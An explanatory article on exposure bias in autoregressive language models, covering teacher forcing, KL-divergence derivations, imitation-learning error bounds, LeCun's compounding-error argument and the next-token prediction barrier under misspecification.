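# Exposure bias in autoregressive language models and the perturbation of training prefixes

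## What exposure bias is

Exposure bias is a loss of quality in machine-generated text that researchers attribute to a difference between how language models train and how they generate text. During training, a model predicts each word of a human-written text from the human-written words before it. During generation, the preceding words are the model's own. A model trained only on human text may continue its own text badly, and because each new word becomes part of the input for the next prediction, one error can lead to others. Researchers have argued since 2015 about how much damage this does. They have proposed many remedies, and one of the easiest is to randomly replace, delete or insert a few of the preceding words during training, so that the model also learns from imperfect text.

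### Training and generating, one token at a time

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The tokens that come before a given token form its prefix. Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, define an autoregressive language model as a function that takes a prefix and a candidate token and returns the probability that this token comes next. Most publicly released large language models are of this kind. Multiplying the next-token probabilities gives the probability of a whole text of $T$ tokens:

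$$Q(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the prefix of token $t$. The formula assumes nothing about language. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over texts breaks up this way.

Suppose each word in the text "cats chase mice" is one token, and a model gives "cats" a probability of 0.01 as the first word, "chase" 0.1 after "cats", and "mice" 0.4 after "cats chase". The whole text then has probability 0.0004. The log loss of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability, here 4.61, 2.30 and 0.92, or 2.61 on average. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, about 13.6, which means the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing evenly among 13.6 tokens at each step. Maximum likelihood training adjusts the parameters to make the training text as probable as possible, which is the same as minimizing the total log loss.

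In the training step for the third word, the prefix "cats chase" comes from the corpus. The model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It gives the correct next word, "mice", a probability of 0.4, so the loss is 0.92, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to raise that probability slightly. The model itself would have written "chase" after "cats" only one time in ten, but the step uses the correct second word regardless. Using the corpus prefix in this way is called teacher forcing. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Williams and Zipser's 1989 work on recurrent networks.

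During generation, the model draws each word from its own distribution. It might draw "cats" first and then "chess", which has a probability of perhaps one in five hundred. It must then produce a distribution over the words that follow "cats chess", because there is no training text to supply "chase" instead. Each word it draws becomes part of the prefix for the next, until it draws a special end-of-sequence token.

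Drawing each token from the model's full distribution, as in this example, is unbiased sampling. Other common decoding rules include greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, and top-k sampling, which draws only from the k most probable tokens. A temperature setting can also sharpen or flatten the distribution before the draw. Only unbiased sampling produces texts with exactly the probabilities $Q$ that the model defines, so it is the natural case for studying how training affected the model.

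### The mismatch and its name

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues described the problem, before it had its present name, in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), which covered image captioning, sentence parsing and speech recognition. They wrote that during generation the true previous token is unknown and is replaced by a token from the model, so errors can accumulate quickly along the sequence. In their explanation, an early mistake becomes an input and may put the model in a state it never encountered in training, where its next output is unreliable. Their remedy, scheduled sampling, mixes some of the model's own tokens into the training prefixes. They did not claim the observation as new. Researchers in control and reinforcement learning had already studied systems in which a few early mistakes change every later situation.

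Five months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues at Facebook AI Research named the problem exposure bias in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). They said it arises when a model is trained only on real data and never has to continue from words it predicted itself. They distinguished it from another problem with the same models, which is that training scores one word at a time while evaluators score whole outputs, for instance by counting the word sequences an output shares with a reference text. A training method could fix either problem without fixing the other.

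The term's meaning has since changed. Ranzato and colleagues used it for the discrepancy between training and generation. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, use it as another name for error amplification, in which small inaccuracies compound until the text no longer resembles the data. Schmidt (2019), in *Generalization in Generation*, remarks that teacher forcing and exposure bias should, if anything, be treated as cause and symptom, but that people use the terms interchangeably.

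Loose terminology matters here because the popular claim has two parts, which *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) separates. The first is that model-written prefixes make generation worse, and the second is that the loss grows as the text gets longer. The first could be true without the second, since a model could lose a constant two percent of quality to its own prefixes at every length. It is therefore useful to reserve "teacher forcing" for the training procedure, "exposure bias" for the loss of quality that people attribute to that procedure, and "error accumulation" for growth of the loss with length.

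### Why maximum likelihood calls for true prefixes

Teacher forcing follows directly from maximising likelihood, and the derivation takes only a few lines.

Let $P$ be the true distribution of texts and $Q$ the model's. The forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the gap between them, averaged over real texts:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\left[\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right].$$

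It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree. Maximum likelihood minimises it, because the expected log loss of a whole text equals this divergence plus the entropy of $P$, and the entropy does not depend on the model. (A corpus is only a sample from $P$, so in practice training minimises an estimate.)

Both $P$ and $Q$ are products of next-token probabilities, and the logarithm turns the ratio of products into a sum:

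$$\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{P(x_t\mid x_{<t})}{Q(x_t\mid x_{<t})}.$$

Now average over texts drawn from $P$. The term for position $t$ involves only the first $t$ tokens, so the rest of the text drops out. What remains is a draw of a prefix from $P$, followed by a draw of the next token from $P$ given that prefix. Averaging over the next token while holding the prefix fixed gives an ordinary KL divergence between two next-token distributions. Hence

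$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim P}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, gives the identity for texts of two tokens. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling KL and Trajectories*, give it for any length, with a large "teacher" model in place of the data.

The prefixes on the right-hand side come from $P$, so finding the model whose whole-text distribution is closest to the data, in this sense, requires averaging the per-token error over true prefixes. Training on other prefixes minimises a different quantity. Schmidt likewise rules out generated prefixes as long as log-likelihood is the only criterion.

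The identity also shows that the mismatch is harmless when the sum is zero. Every term is then zero, so the model matches $P$ after every prefix that real text can contain. The model therefore samples from $P$, and its own prefixes are distributed exactly like human ones, so exposure bias cannot arise even though the model was never trained on its own output.

A fit that is merely good still gives some protection, and it is worth seeing why, since the loss applies only to true prefixes. To arrive at a prefix that humans never write, the model must first have put probability on a token that the true distribution rules out. That earlier step started from a true prefix, and it cost log loss there. Cao and Vempala turn the point into a bound. Take any yes-or-no test that looks at a prefix and the $k$ tokens after it, and compare how often real continuations and the model's own continuations pass,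 starting from true prefixes. With texts of $n$ tokens, the pass rates differ on average by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{2n}\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

For a divergence of 0.01 per token and a window of ten tokens, the bound is 0.22. The bound holds but is loose, and it gets looser as the window grows.

Exposure bias therefore requires an imperfect model. Every real model is imperfect because its corpus is finite, its optimiser stops at some point, and its architecture may be unable to represent the true distribution under any parameter setting, which is called misspecification. The imperfection can be hard to detect from the loss. If a model is correct except that it puts one percent of its probability on impossible tokens, its loss rises by only $-\log 0.99$, about 0.01 per token, which raises a perplexity of 20 to about 20.2. Once the model draws an impossible token, the identity no longer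 constrains it, because the new prefix has probability zero under $P$ and so carries no weight in the sum. What the model writes next depends on how its network extrapolates. Whether such errors compound over a long text depends largely on misspecification, according to the analysis by Rohatgi and colleagues.

### Schmidt's argument that the issue is generalization

Schmidt argues that exposure bias is a lack of generalization with respect to some measure other than likelihood, so it can occur even when the training procedure is correct for its own objective. According to Schmidt, people who complain about exposure bias rarely state which measure they mean.

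He starts from the observation that a model with enough capacity can match its training distribution under teacher forcing, so any failures must involve text outside the corpus. No corpus covers more than a small fraction of the possible prefixes. Older models, which predicted from counts of short word sequences, handled this by looking at only the last few words and smoothing the counts. Neural models instead compute a representation of the whole prefix, in the hope that the representation of an unfamiliar prefix will be similar to those of familiar ones. Whether it is depends on how well the model generalizes.

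The clause about another measure is there because held-out log loss cannot distinguish malformed sentences from good ones that are missing from the test set. Schmidt considers four sentences that a trained model might generate: one that appears in the test set, two good ones that appear in neither the training set nor the test set, and one that is malformed. Test likelihood rewards the probability that the model gives to the first sentence, and giving probability to any of the other three lowers the score by the same amount. But a reader who says that a model degenerates when it generates is complaining about the malformed sentence, so the reader is judging the model by something other than test likelihood.

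Schmidt therefore concludes that the proposed remedies for exposure bias are regularizers, methods that fit the training data less closely in order to do better on new data. His experiments give this limited support. He trained small recurrent models on a million sentences from a corpus of books, with a tenth held out. The plain language model had a negative log-likelihood of 47.65 per sentence on the training data and 53.01 on the held-out data. Scheduled sampling that kept 99 percent of the true words gave 48.08 and 52.90. Schmidt's own method, which mixes in the model's predictions after nudging them towards words similar in meaning to the true one, gave 48.06 and 52.87. Both methods fit the training data slightly worse and the held-out data slightly better, as expected from regularization, but the held-out gain was about a quarter of one percent.

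Simply hiding prefix words did not help. In a variant of the model with an extra latent variable, hiding one percent of them raised the held-out loss from 52.66 to 52.86, and hiding ten percent raised it to 54.65.

These numbers are all likelihoods, but Schmidt's proposition is that exposure bias concerns something else. He leaves evaluation by human readers to future work, so the proposition rests on his argument, and the experiments only illustrate it. The argument is good, but "generalization" is not quite the right word. It ordinarily means doing well on fresh examples from the same source as the training data. Model-written prefixes come from a different source, which changes whenever the model does, and testing on held-out human text cannot measure how a model behaves after a prefix that humans never write.

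### Averaging over the model's own prefixes

An objective that does average over model-written prefixes exists, and it comes from swapping the two distributions. The reverse KL divergence averages over texts that the model generates:

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\left[\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\right].$$

The derivation runs exactly as before, except that every average is now over $Q$:

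$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{x_{<t}\sim Q}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(Q(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,P(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\Big].$$

An example shows how much the choice can matter. Suppose that real two-word texts begin with "cats" 99 percent of the time and with "chess" one percent, while the model begins with "chess" ten percent of the time. After "cats", the model's probabilities for the second word are exactly right. After "chess", real texts continue with "club" with probability 0.9 and "board" with probability 0.1, but the model gives each 0.5.

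| | First word | Second word | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward KL (true prefixes) | 0.071 | 0.01 × 0.368 = 0.004 | 0.075 |
| Reverse KL (model's prefixes) | 0.144 | 0.10 × 0.511 = 0.051 | 0.196 |

The model's poor handling of "chess" accounts for five percent of the forward divergence and 26 percent of the reverse divergence. Teacher forcing therefore does very little to correct what the model predicts after "chess", even though one in ten generated texts starts with that word.

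Both divergences reach zero only at $Q=P$, so with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising either one gives the same result. Huszár points out that the results differ when the model is too simple for the data. If the data has two peaks and the model can have only one, minimising the forward divergence spreads the model over both peaks and the empty region between them, while minimising the reverse divergence puts it on the larger peak and misses the smaller one. Huszár argues that the reverse divergence is closer to what a human judge of samples cares about, since the judge is put off by text that is improbable given what the judge knows of the language.

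Huszár offers a rival explanation, that models trained by maximum likelihood write strange sentences because the forward divergence gives only a small penalty for placing probability where real text has none. The same would be true of an image generator that has no prefixes, so part of what people call exposure bias may come from the direction of the divergence rather than from prefixes. Zhao and colleagues show that, at the level of single tokens, the source of the prefixes and the direction of the comparison are independent choices. This gives four possible objectives, while the whole-text formulas yield only two. Arora and colleagues, for example, measure generation error with a mixed objective that takes prefixes from the model and uses a forward comparison at each token.

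Developers cannot train on the reverse divergence with a corpus alone, because it requires the true probability of text that the model wrote, and a corpus contains samples from $P$ without their probabilities. A corpus has no examples of how "cats chess" continues. Huszár adds that the reverse divergence is not well defined against a finite sample, which gives probability zero to nearly everything a model might write. Zhao and colleagues can compute it because their $P$ is a larger language model, which returns a next-token distribution for any prefix.

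### Failures that resemble exposure bias

Exposure bias is hard to diagnose from generated text alone because four other failures produce similar output. Each of these failures has a case that isolates it.

A model can make next-token errors even when the prefix is correct. For example, a model that predicts from only the last two words will probably continue the human-written prefix "the keys to the cabinet" with "is" instead of "are". This error comes from the model's next-token distribution on true text, which is what perplexity measures. He and colleagues introduced a check that works on any model. It compares the model's continuation of a human-written prefix with its continuation of one of its own prefixes of the same length. If the continuations are equally poor, the model's own prefixes are not the cause.

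Teacher forcing can cause next-token errors that are not exposure bias. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) studies a path-finding task on a graph in which the hard part is choosing the first node, since each later node can be worked out from the one before it. A model trained on true prefixes can learn this easy lookup and never learn to plan. It fails at the first node but completes the path correctly if given that node, so its errors do not compound. A different model can learn to plan and pick the correct next node with probability $1-\epsilon$ at every step, yet still fail on long paths because its few errors compound. Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest that a wrapper that lets a model backtrack might fix the compounding errors, but they see no way to fix the failure to plan after training.

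Suppose the data are flips of a coin that lands heads 51 percent of the time, and the model matches their distribution exactly. Unbiased sampling from the model gives output indistinguishable from real flips, but greedy decoding gives heads every time. Exposure bias is zero here by the chain-rule identity, so the repetition comes from greedy decoding.

Real models show a large effect of the same kind. Arora and colleagues gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, 50-token passages of Wikipedia text to continue. With the same parameters, its score for repeated four-token sequences was 0.90 under greedy decoding and 0.19 under plain sampling, against 0.03 for human text. Arora and colleagues take this as evidence for exposure bias, arguing that decoding doesn't change the per-token error on true prefixes, so the better text must come from less accumulation of error. This doesn't follow, because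 the coin model's greedy output is degenerate even though it has no error to accumulate. Exposure bias might still explain the smaller gap between 0.19 and 0.03, but so might ordinary next-token error. The same caution applies to the founding work by Ranzato and colleagues, whose generation rule takes the most probable word at each step. A decoding rule could also hide exposure bias, and He and colleagues avoid top-k sampling for this reason, since it improves the model's prefixes.

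Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift*, use "hallucination" for fluent translations that are unrelated to the source text. Others use it for any confident falsehood, which can occur without exposure bias. For example, a model given the human-written prefix "The novelist was born in" may continue with a plausible but wrong year. The year is the first token the model generates, so there is no model-written prefix yet and exposure bias cannot have caused the error. The sentences that follow may describe a life consistent with the wrong year, but this need not be a fault in how the model treats its own text, because real biographies are consistent with the birth years they state.

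Wang and Sennrich treat exposure bias and hallucination as distinct. They hypothesise that exposure bias worsens hallucination in translation, particularly on subjects the training data did not cover. Some later writing conflates the two. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) claims that a model that drifts outside its training data "inevitably degenerates into hallucination". "Inevitably" is too strong, given that He and colleagues saw a model continue even shuffled text with fairly good sentences.

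**Prompts unlike the training data.** In exposure bias, the prompt is ordinary and the unfamiliar text comes from the model's own earlier tokens. A prompt can also be unfamiliar itself, as when a model trained on encyclopedia articles is given a note in a nurse's private shorthand. Even the first predicted token then depends on an unfamiliar prefix. Cen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) study this second problem in *Perturbation is All You Need for Extrapolating Language Models*. They ask how well a model predicts outside the training support, which is the set of sequences that occur in the training data. They regard this as the normal condition of use, since real prompts almost never match a training text exactly.

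Their method perturbs training prefixes, as do several proposed remedies for exposure bias. A model trained on perturbed prefixes might do better on unfamiliar prompts, when continuing its own imperfect text, or both, so an improvement on unfamiliar prompts alone is no evidence that exposure bias has decreased.

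## When errors compound and when they do not

The harm a bad token does depends on what the model writes after it. Suppose that at each token a generated text is either on the training support or off it. Almost every long prefix is new, so "on the support" means close enough to the training data for the model to predict normally. Suppose also that a text on the support leaves it with probability 0.01 per token. On average, 57 percent of the first 200 tokens are off the support if the text never returns, but only about 2 percent are if it returns with probability 0.5 per token.

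Write $a$ for the probability of leaving and $r$ for the probability of returning. After $t$ tokens the text is off the support with probability

$$p_t=\frac{a}{a+r}\Big(1-(1-a-r)^t\Big).$$

Adding this up over all tokens, with $a=0.01$, gives the expected number of off-support tokens:

| Return probability per token | 20 tokens | 40 tokens | 200 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 7.2 | 114 |
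| 0.05 | 1.5 | 4.3 | 31 |
| 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 3.9 |

If the model never returns to familiar prefixes after an error, doubling the length from 20 to 40 tokens multiplies the number of errors by 3.7, close to the fourfold increase of quadratic growth. If it returns with probability 0.5, doubling the length roughly doubles the number of errors, so the text gets no worse as it goes on.

The leaving rate is the same in every row. The chain-rule identity implies that log loss on human text depends on the leaving rate and hardly at all on the return rate, so two models with the same perplexity could belong in the top and bottom rows. Disagreements about exposure bias are mostly about the return rate.

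### The quadratic bound from imitation learning

The theory of compounding errors comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to copy an expert from recordings of the expert's actions, such as a human driver's steering. The simplest method, behavior cloning, trains the program to predict the expert's action in each recorded situation. Training a language model with teacher forcing is a special case of behavior cloning in which the situation is the prefix, the action is the next token, and the expert is the human author.

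Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the regret of such a copy, its extra cost compared with the expert's, can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let $\epsilon$ be the probability that the copy chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations the expert encounters, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Over $H$ steps, the copy's total cost is then at most $H^2\epsilon$ more than the expert's.

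The chance that the copy departs from the expert anywhere in $H$ steps is at most $H\epsilon$, the sum of the chances at each step. The two runs are identical until the first departure, and after it the copy loses at most 1 per step, or $H$ in total, so its expected extra loss is at most $H \cdot H\epsilon = H^2\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.001, the bound is 10 for 100 steps and 40 for 200. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the square to the copy's inability to recover from a mistake, the case in the top row of the table.

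The bound is tight, in that some problems reach it up to a constant. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite a sequence-prediction example that Kääriäinen published in 2006. A predictor that errs with probability $\epsilon$ when it sees the correct previous output makes, on average,

$$\frac{H}{2}-\frac{1-(1-2\epsilon)^{H+1}}{4\epsilon}+\frac12$$

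mistakes when it sees its own. This is the two-state model with both probabilities equal to $\epsilon$. For an error rate of one percent and 200 tokens it gives 76 mistakes, while an error rate that stayed at one percent would give two.

Some assumptions behind the quadratic bound fit text badly. The expert is deterministic, so each situation has one right action and any other counts as a mistake. Human writers can choose among several acceptable words, and a model that writes "however" where the author wrote "but" has not made an error in any useful sense. The probability $\epsilon$ covers only situations that the expert reaches, and the theorem assumes nothing about what the copy does elsewhere. The bound is therefore the worst case for a given $\epsilon$, and a particular model may accumulate far less error.

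Ross and colleagues also give a condition under which the growth is only linear. If the copy errs with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations it reaches on its own, and one wrong action costs at most $u$ extra when the expert then takes over, the total extra cost is at most $uH\epsilon$. When the expert can recover within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. Their algorithm, DAgger, gets a low error rate in the situations the copy reaches by running the copy, asking the expert for the right action in each one, and training on the answers. For text, this would mean asking a person for the next word after a machine-written prefix.

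The constant $u$ measures how well the expert recovers from an error, whereas the return rate in the two-state model describes how often the copy recovers. A good editor could take over after almost any odd word and finish a sensible paragraph, so $u$ is probably small for most prose. A language model trained only on clean text may still fail to recover from such a word.

Errors can grow faster than the square of the horizon in other settings. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves lower bounds on error that are exponential in the horizon for problems such as controlling a physical system. A copied steering angle is never exactly right, and unstable dynamics can multiply a small error at every step. The argument above relies on the two runs staying identical until the first departure, so it applies to text, where tokens can match exactly, but not to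 steering.

### Log loss when the model class contains the truth

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that the dependence on length can disappear. Their main assumption is that the model class, the set of distributions the model can represent, contains the true distribution.

Their result uses a measure of distance between distributions over whole texts, the squared Hellinger distance:

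$$D_H^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2.$$

$D_H$ is 0 when the distributions agree and 2 when they have no text in common. If a judge gives every text a score between 0 and 1, the average scores of human and model texts differ by at most $D_H$.

Suppose the class contains $N$ candidate models and training picks the one with the lowest total log loss on $n$ texts. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the chosen model $\hat Q$ satisfies

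$$D_H^2(\hat Q,P)\le\frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

The length of the texts does not appear in the bound. With a million candidates, 10,000 training texts and $\delta=0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.0034, so $D_H$ is at most 0.058. Any judge's average scores for human and model texts can then differ by at most 0.058, whether the texts have 20 tokens or 20,000.

The length drops out because, by the chain rule, next-token training is maximum likelihood over whole texts, so standard results about maximum likelihood apply to whole texts directly. Ross and Bagnell multiply an average error per step by the length to bound the probability of an error anywhere in the run. Foster and colleagues bound that probability without using the per-step average. They also show that, for a deterministic expert, the copy and the expert are as likely to disagree somewhere along the copy's run as somewhere along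 the expert's, because the two runs are the same up to the first disagreement. The probability of an error anywhere in the run is therefore the same on the model's own prefixes as on the human prefixes used in training.

Length can still matter in other ways, even with "no explicit dependence" on it. If a model had separate parameters for every position, $\log N$ would grow with length. This is less of a concern for transformers, the networks behind current language models, because they use the same parameters at every position. The task can also get harder as sequences get longer. In one experiment, Foster and colleagues trained a network to close open brackets in the right order by copying an expert network of the same architecture, and the copy did worse on longer sequences. They attribute this to the expert needing larger weights for longer sequences. In a walking simulation and an Atari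 game, where longer runs were no harder to represent, the copy's shortfall did not grow significantly with length.

The gap also depends on how the text is scored. The example above used one score between 0 and 1 for the whole text. If the judge instead adds up a score for each token, the total can reach $H$, and the bound on the gap grows in proportion to $H$ when the expert makes random choices, as human writers do. In the worst case, keeping the total gap constant then takes a number of training texts proportional to $H^2$. Foster and colleagues prove that no method avoids this in general, even one that can ask the expert for corrections. If the model class contains the expert's distribution and shares parameters across positions, such corrections do not generally improve how error depends on length.

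In their experiments, Foster and colleagues gave the learner the same architecture as the expert, which ensured that the model class contained the expert. The guarantee depends on the class containing whatever produced the data, and nobody can ensure that for human text.

### LeCun's exponential argument

Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, made the best-known argument that errors must compound. A Japanese note that reproduces his wording, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("autoregressive LLMs always err"), defines $e$ as the probability that a generated token leaves the tree of correct answers. An answer of $H$ tokens is then correct with probability $(1-e)^H$. If $e$ is one percent, a 100-token answer is correct 37 percent of the time, and the probability halves about every 70 tokens. Training can reduce $e$, but LeCun argues that it cannot remove the problem and that a solution would need models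 that are not autoregressive. He still held this view in September 2025, when he told a seminar at New York University that "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" (PPC Land, *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*).

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and identifies three premises behind it: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and no error is recoverable. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun himself conceded that independence is a strong assumption, and Fridman asked in reply whether the text might correct itself. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) discusses the interview in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*

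The argument does not require errors to be independent. Let $e_t$ be the probability of leaving the tree at token $t$, given that the text has not left it before. The probability of a correct answer is the product of the factors $1-e_t$, however the errors depend on one another, and it falls exponentially with length whenever $e_t$ stays above a fixed positive floor. The assumption to question is therefore that such a floor exists. If $e_t$ were $0.01/t$, for instance, a 200-token answer would be correct 94 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent for a constant 0.01.

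Foster and colleagues show that, with a deterministic expert and a model class that contains the truth, the probability of any departure over the whole text has a bound that does not grow with length. If $e_t$ stayed above a fixed positive value, this probability would exceed the bound once the texts were long enough. LeCun's argument therefore has to assume that the model class is inadequate, that longer texts demand a larger class, or that there is too little data.

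The premise about recovery is partly a matter of definition. A token leaves the tree of correct answers only if no correct answer can follow it. A wrong digit does this when the whole output is one number. But in a page of reasoning, the model may be able to write that the last line was wrong and redo it, in which case the wrong line never left the tree. For such outputs, $e$ is much smaller than the rate of ordinary mistakes. A high return rate doesn't help, however, if a single slip ruins the result and the model cannot go back and fix it. In the two-state model with a leaving rate of 0.01, a 200-token text avoids every slip with probability 0.13, whatever the return rate.

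Long repetitive calculations are close to this case. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on tasks such as arithmetic that have one right output. They derived a formula for accuracy as a function of task complexity, with parameters for an elementary noise rate and the number of plausible wrong tokens. It fitted most of the tasks well. In their account, small errors in the attention mechanism, the part of the network that looks up earlier tokens, build up until they cross a threshold and produce a wrong token. So errors accumulate in current models on some tasks, but the accumulation they describe happens inside the network before it writes a wrong token, while exposure bias concerns what happens afterwards.

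Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the premise of equal error rates. They divide tokens into $k$ key tokens, which depend on distant context, and the rest, whose error rate they expect to fall towards zero as context builds up. The probability of a correct text is then roughly

$$(1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{H-k}.$$

If $k$ grows logarithmically with length, correctness decays only as a power of the length, and if $k$ stops growing, correctness stops falling.

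The weak point is how $k$ grows. Arbuzov and colleagues' main evidence is a measurement that about 9 percent of tokens in natural text are key tokens. But a constant 9 percent makes $k$ proportional to length, which gives exponential decay again at about a tenth of the speed. Slower growth of $k$ is a hypothesis, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured the three quantities together on one benchmark. They are more persuasive about what happens after a key error. The later tokens agree with the wrong choice, so the text leaves LeCun's tree but stays fluent.

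A commenter on the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on Autoregressive LLMs are doomed* makes the related point that text outside the training distribution need not be incoherent or false. Miranda proposes to settle the matter by fitting both the exponential formula and a two-state model with recovery to success rates at different lengths. The systems in that proposal include a verifier, such as a proof checker, that lets the language model backtrack after an invalid step. A better fit for the two-state model would show that language models recover with a verifier, but they might still not recover on their own.

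### Misspecification and the next-token barrier

When the model class does not contain the true distribution, error can again depend on sequence length. Rohatgi and colleagues study this case, called misspecification. They also measure error by squared Hellinger distance, which stays small when a model misses only rare texts. If a model gives probability zero to texts that people write one percent of the time but is accurate on the rest, the forward KL divergence is infinite, while the squared Hellinger distance is about 0.01.

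A misspecified model cannot reach zero error, so Rohatgi and colleagues compare it with the best model in its class, $\mathcal Q$. They look for the smallest factor $C$ such that

$$D_H^2(\hat Q,P)\le C\cdot\min_{Q\in\mathcal Q}D_H^2(Q,P)+\text{a term that vanishes with more data}.$$

They call $C$ the approximation factor. If $C$ is 1, training finds a model as good as the best in its class. If $C$ grows with text length, training on longer texts can yield a model many times worse than the best in the class, which they call error amplification.

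Under log loss the factor does grow. In their example the best model has a squared distance of at most $\epsilon^2$, while the model with the lowest log loss has one of order $\epsilon^2H$. As a numerical illustration, let the answers be 100 tokens long. One prompt in a thousand is "rare", and its correct answer is the letter b a hundred times. Ten percent of prompts are "odd" and the rest are ordinary, and the correct answer to both kinds is the letter a a hundred times. The class has two models. Model A is perfect except on rare prompts, where it gives b a probability of 0.37 at each token. Model B is perfect except on odd prompts, where it gets the first token wrong one time in five.

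| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers with an error | 0.1% | 2% |
| Average log loss per answer | 0.100 | 0.022 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.002 | 0.021 |

Model A is better by a factor of ten, but its log loss is more than four times as high, so maximum likelihood selects model B. Each rare prompt adds a loss of 1 per token to model A's total, or 100 per answer, even though an answer can only be wrong once. In the general construction, the share of odd prompts grows with answer length. At 200 tokens it is 20 percent, and model B is 21 times worse than model A.

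No error in this example leads to another. When model B gets the first token wrong, it then correctly continues with a's. The harm comes from choosing the wrong model, and it would be just as large if every prefix at generation time were human-written. Error amplification in the sense of Rohatgi and colleagues therefore differs from the drift in the two-state model.

The type of misspecification also matters. Foster and colleagues show that log loss keeps its length-free guarantee if some model in the class is close to the truth in chi-squared divergence, a stricter measure than Hellinger distance. Model A is close to the truth in Hellinger distance but extremely far from it in chi-squared divergence, because it assigns a probability of about $e^{-100}$ to the correct answer to a rare prompt.

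Rohatgi and colleagues then consider better training methods. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares candidate models on whole texts, achieves a constant factor, so the data contain enough information to avoid amplification. But the method is impractical for large models, because it requires finding the model that does best in its worst comparison with any other, and each comparison multiplies probability ratios over the entire text. Log loss with smoothed probabilities and cross-validation achieves a factor roughly proportional to $H$. The smoothing needs the true next-token probabilities, which are available when a small model learns from a larger one but not when it learns from a corpus.

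They also prove that methods of this kind cannot do better than linear growth, a limit they call the next-token prediction barrier. The proof is about an "iterative learner", which fixes the model's rule for position 1, then position 2, and so on, with access to the true distribution only up to the current position. In the proof, the correct answer to every prompt is the same secret string of $H$ bits. At each position, the learner must pick a rule that contains a guess at the whole string. The rule outputs the right bit as long as the guess is right so far, except on the one prompt that equals the guess, where it outputs junk. If every position used the true string as its guess, the model would fail on only one prompt. But the learner has no access to the later bits, so its early guesses differ from its later ones, and each different guess makes the model fail on a different prompt. The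 expected error is at least $H/8$ times that of the best model.

The theorem is about a ratio of tiny quantities. The best model fails on one prompt in $2^H$. For 20-token answers, that is about one in a million, and the bound for the learner is 2.5 in a million. Rohatgi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave a stronger construction as an open question.

Their last main result limits what any efficient algorithm can achieve, including those that do not work token by token. They study autoregressive linear models, in which the features of the text are fixed and training adjusts only a weight for each feature. They assume that learning parities with noise, a problem on which some cryptography relies, is hard. The problem is to find a hidden subset of bits from examples labeled, with occasional errors, by whether the subset contains an odd number of ones. Under this assumption, no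 polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a factor that grows more slowly than every power of $H$. This does not rule out a factor such as $\sqrt H$. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they give an algorithm that learns blocks of $K$ tokens at a time and achieves a factor of about $H/K$, but the time and data it needs rise steeply with $K$.

### Whether the barrier covers perturbed prefixes

Training on perturbed prefixes keeps the per-token form of the loss. Cen and colleagues draw $m$ altered copies $\tilde x_{<t}$ of each prefix and minimize

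$$-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\sum_{t}\log Q\big(x_t\mid\tilde x^{(i)}_{<t}\big).$$

Rohatgi and colleagues use "next-token prediction" to mean minimizing any sum of token-wise losses, which includes training on perturbed prefixes. Their formal reduction, however, covers only losses that depend on the probability the model gives to a token after its true prefix, and in perturbed training the model sees an altered prefix. Whether the theorem applies therefore depends on whether an iterative learner could carry out the perturbed training.

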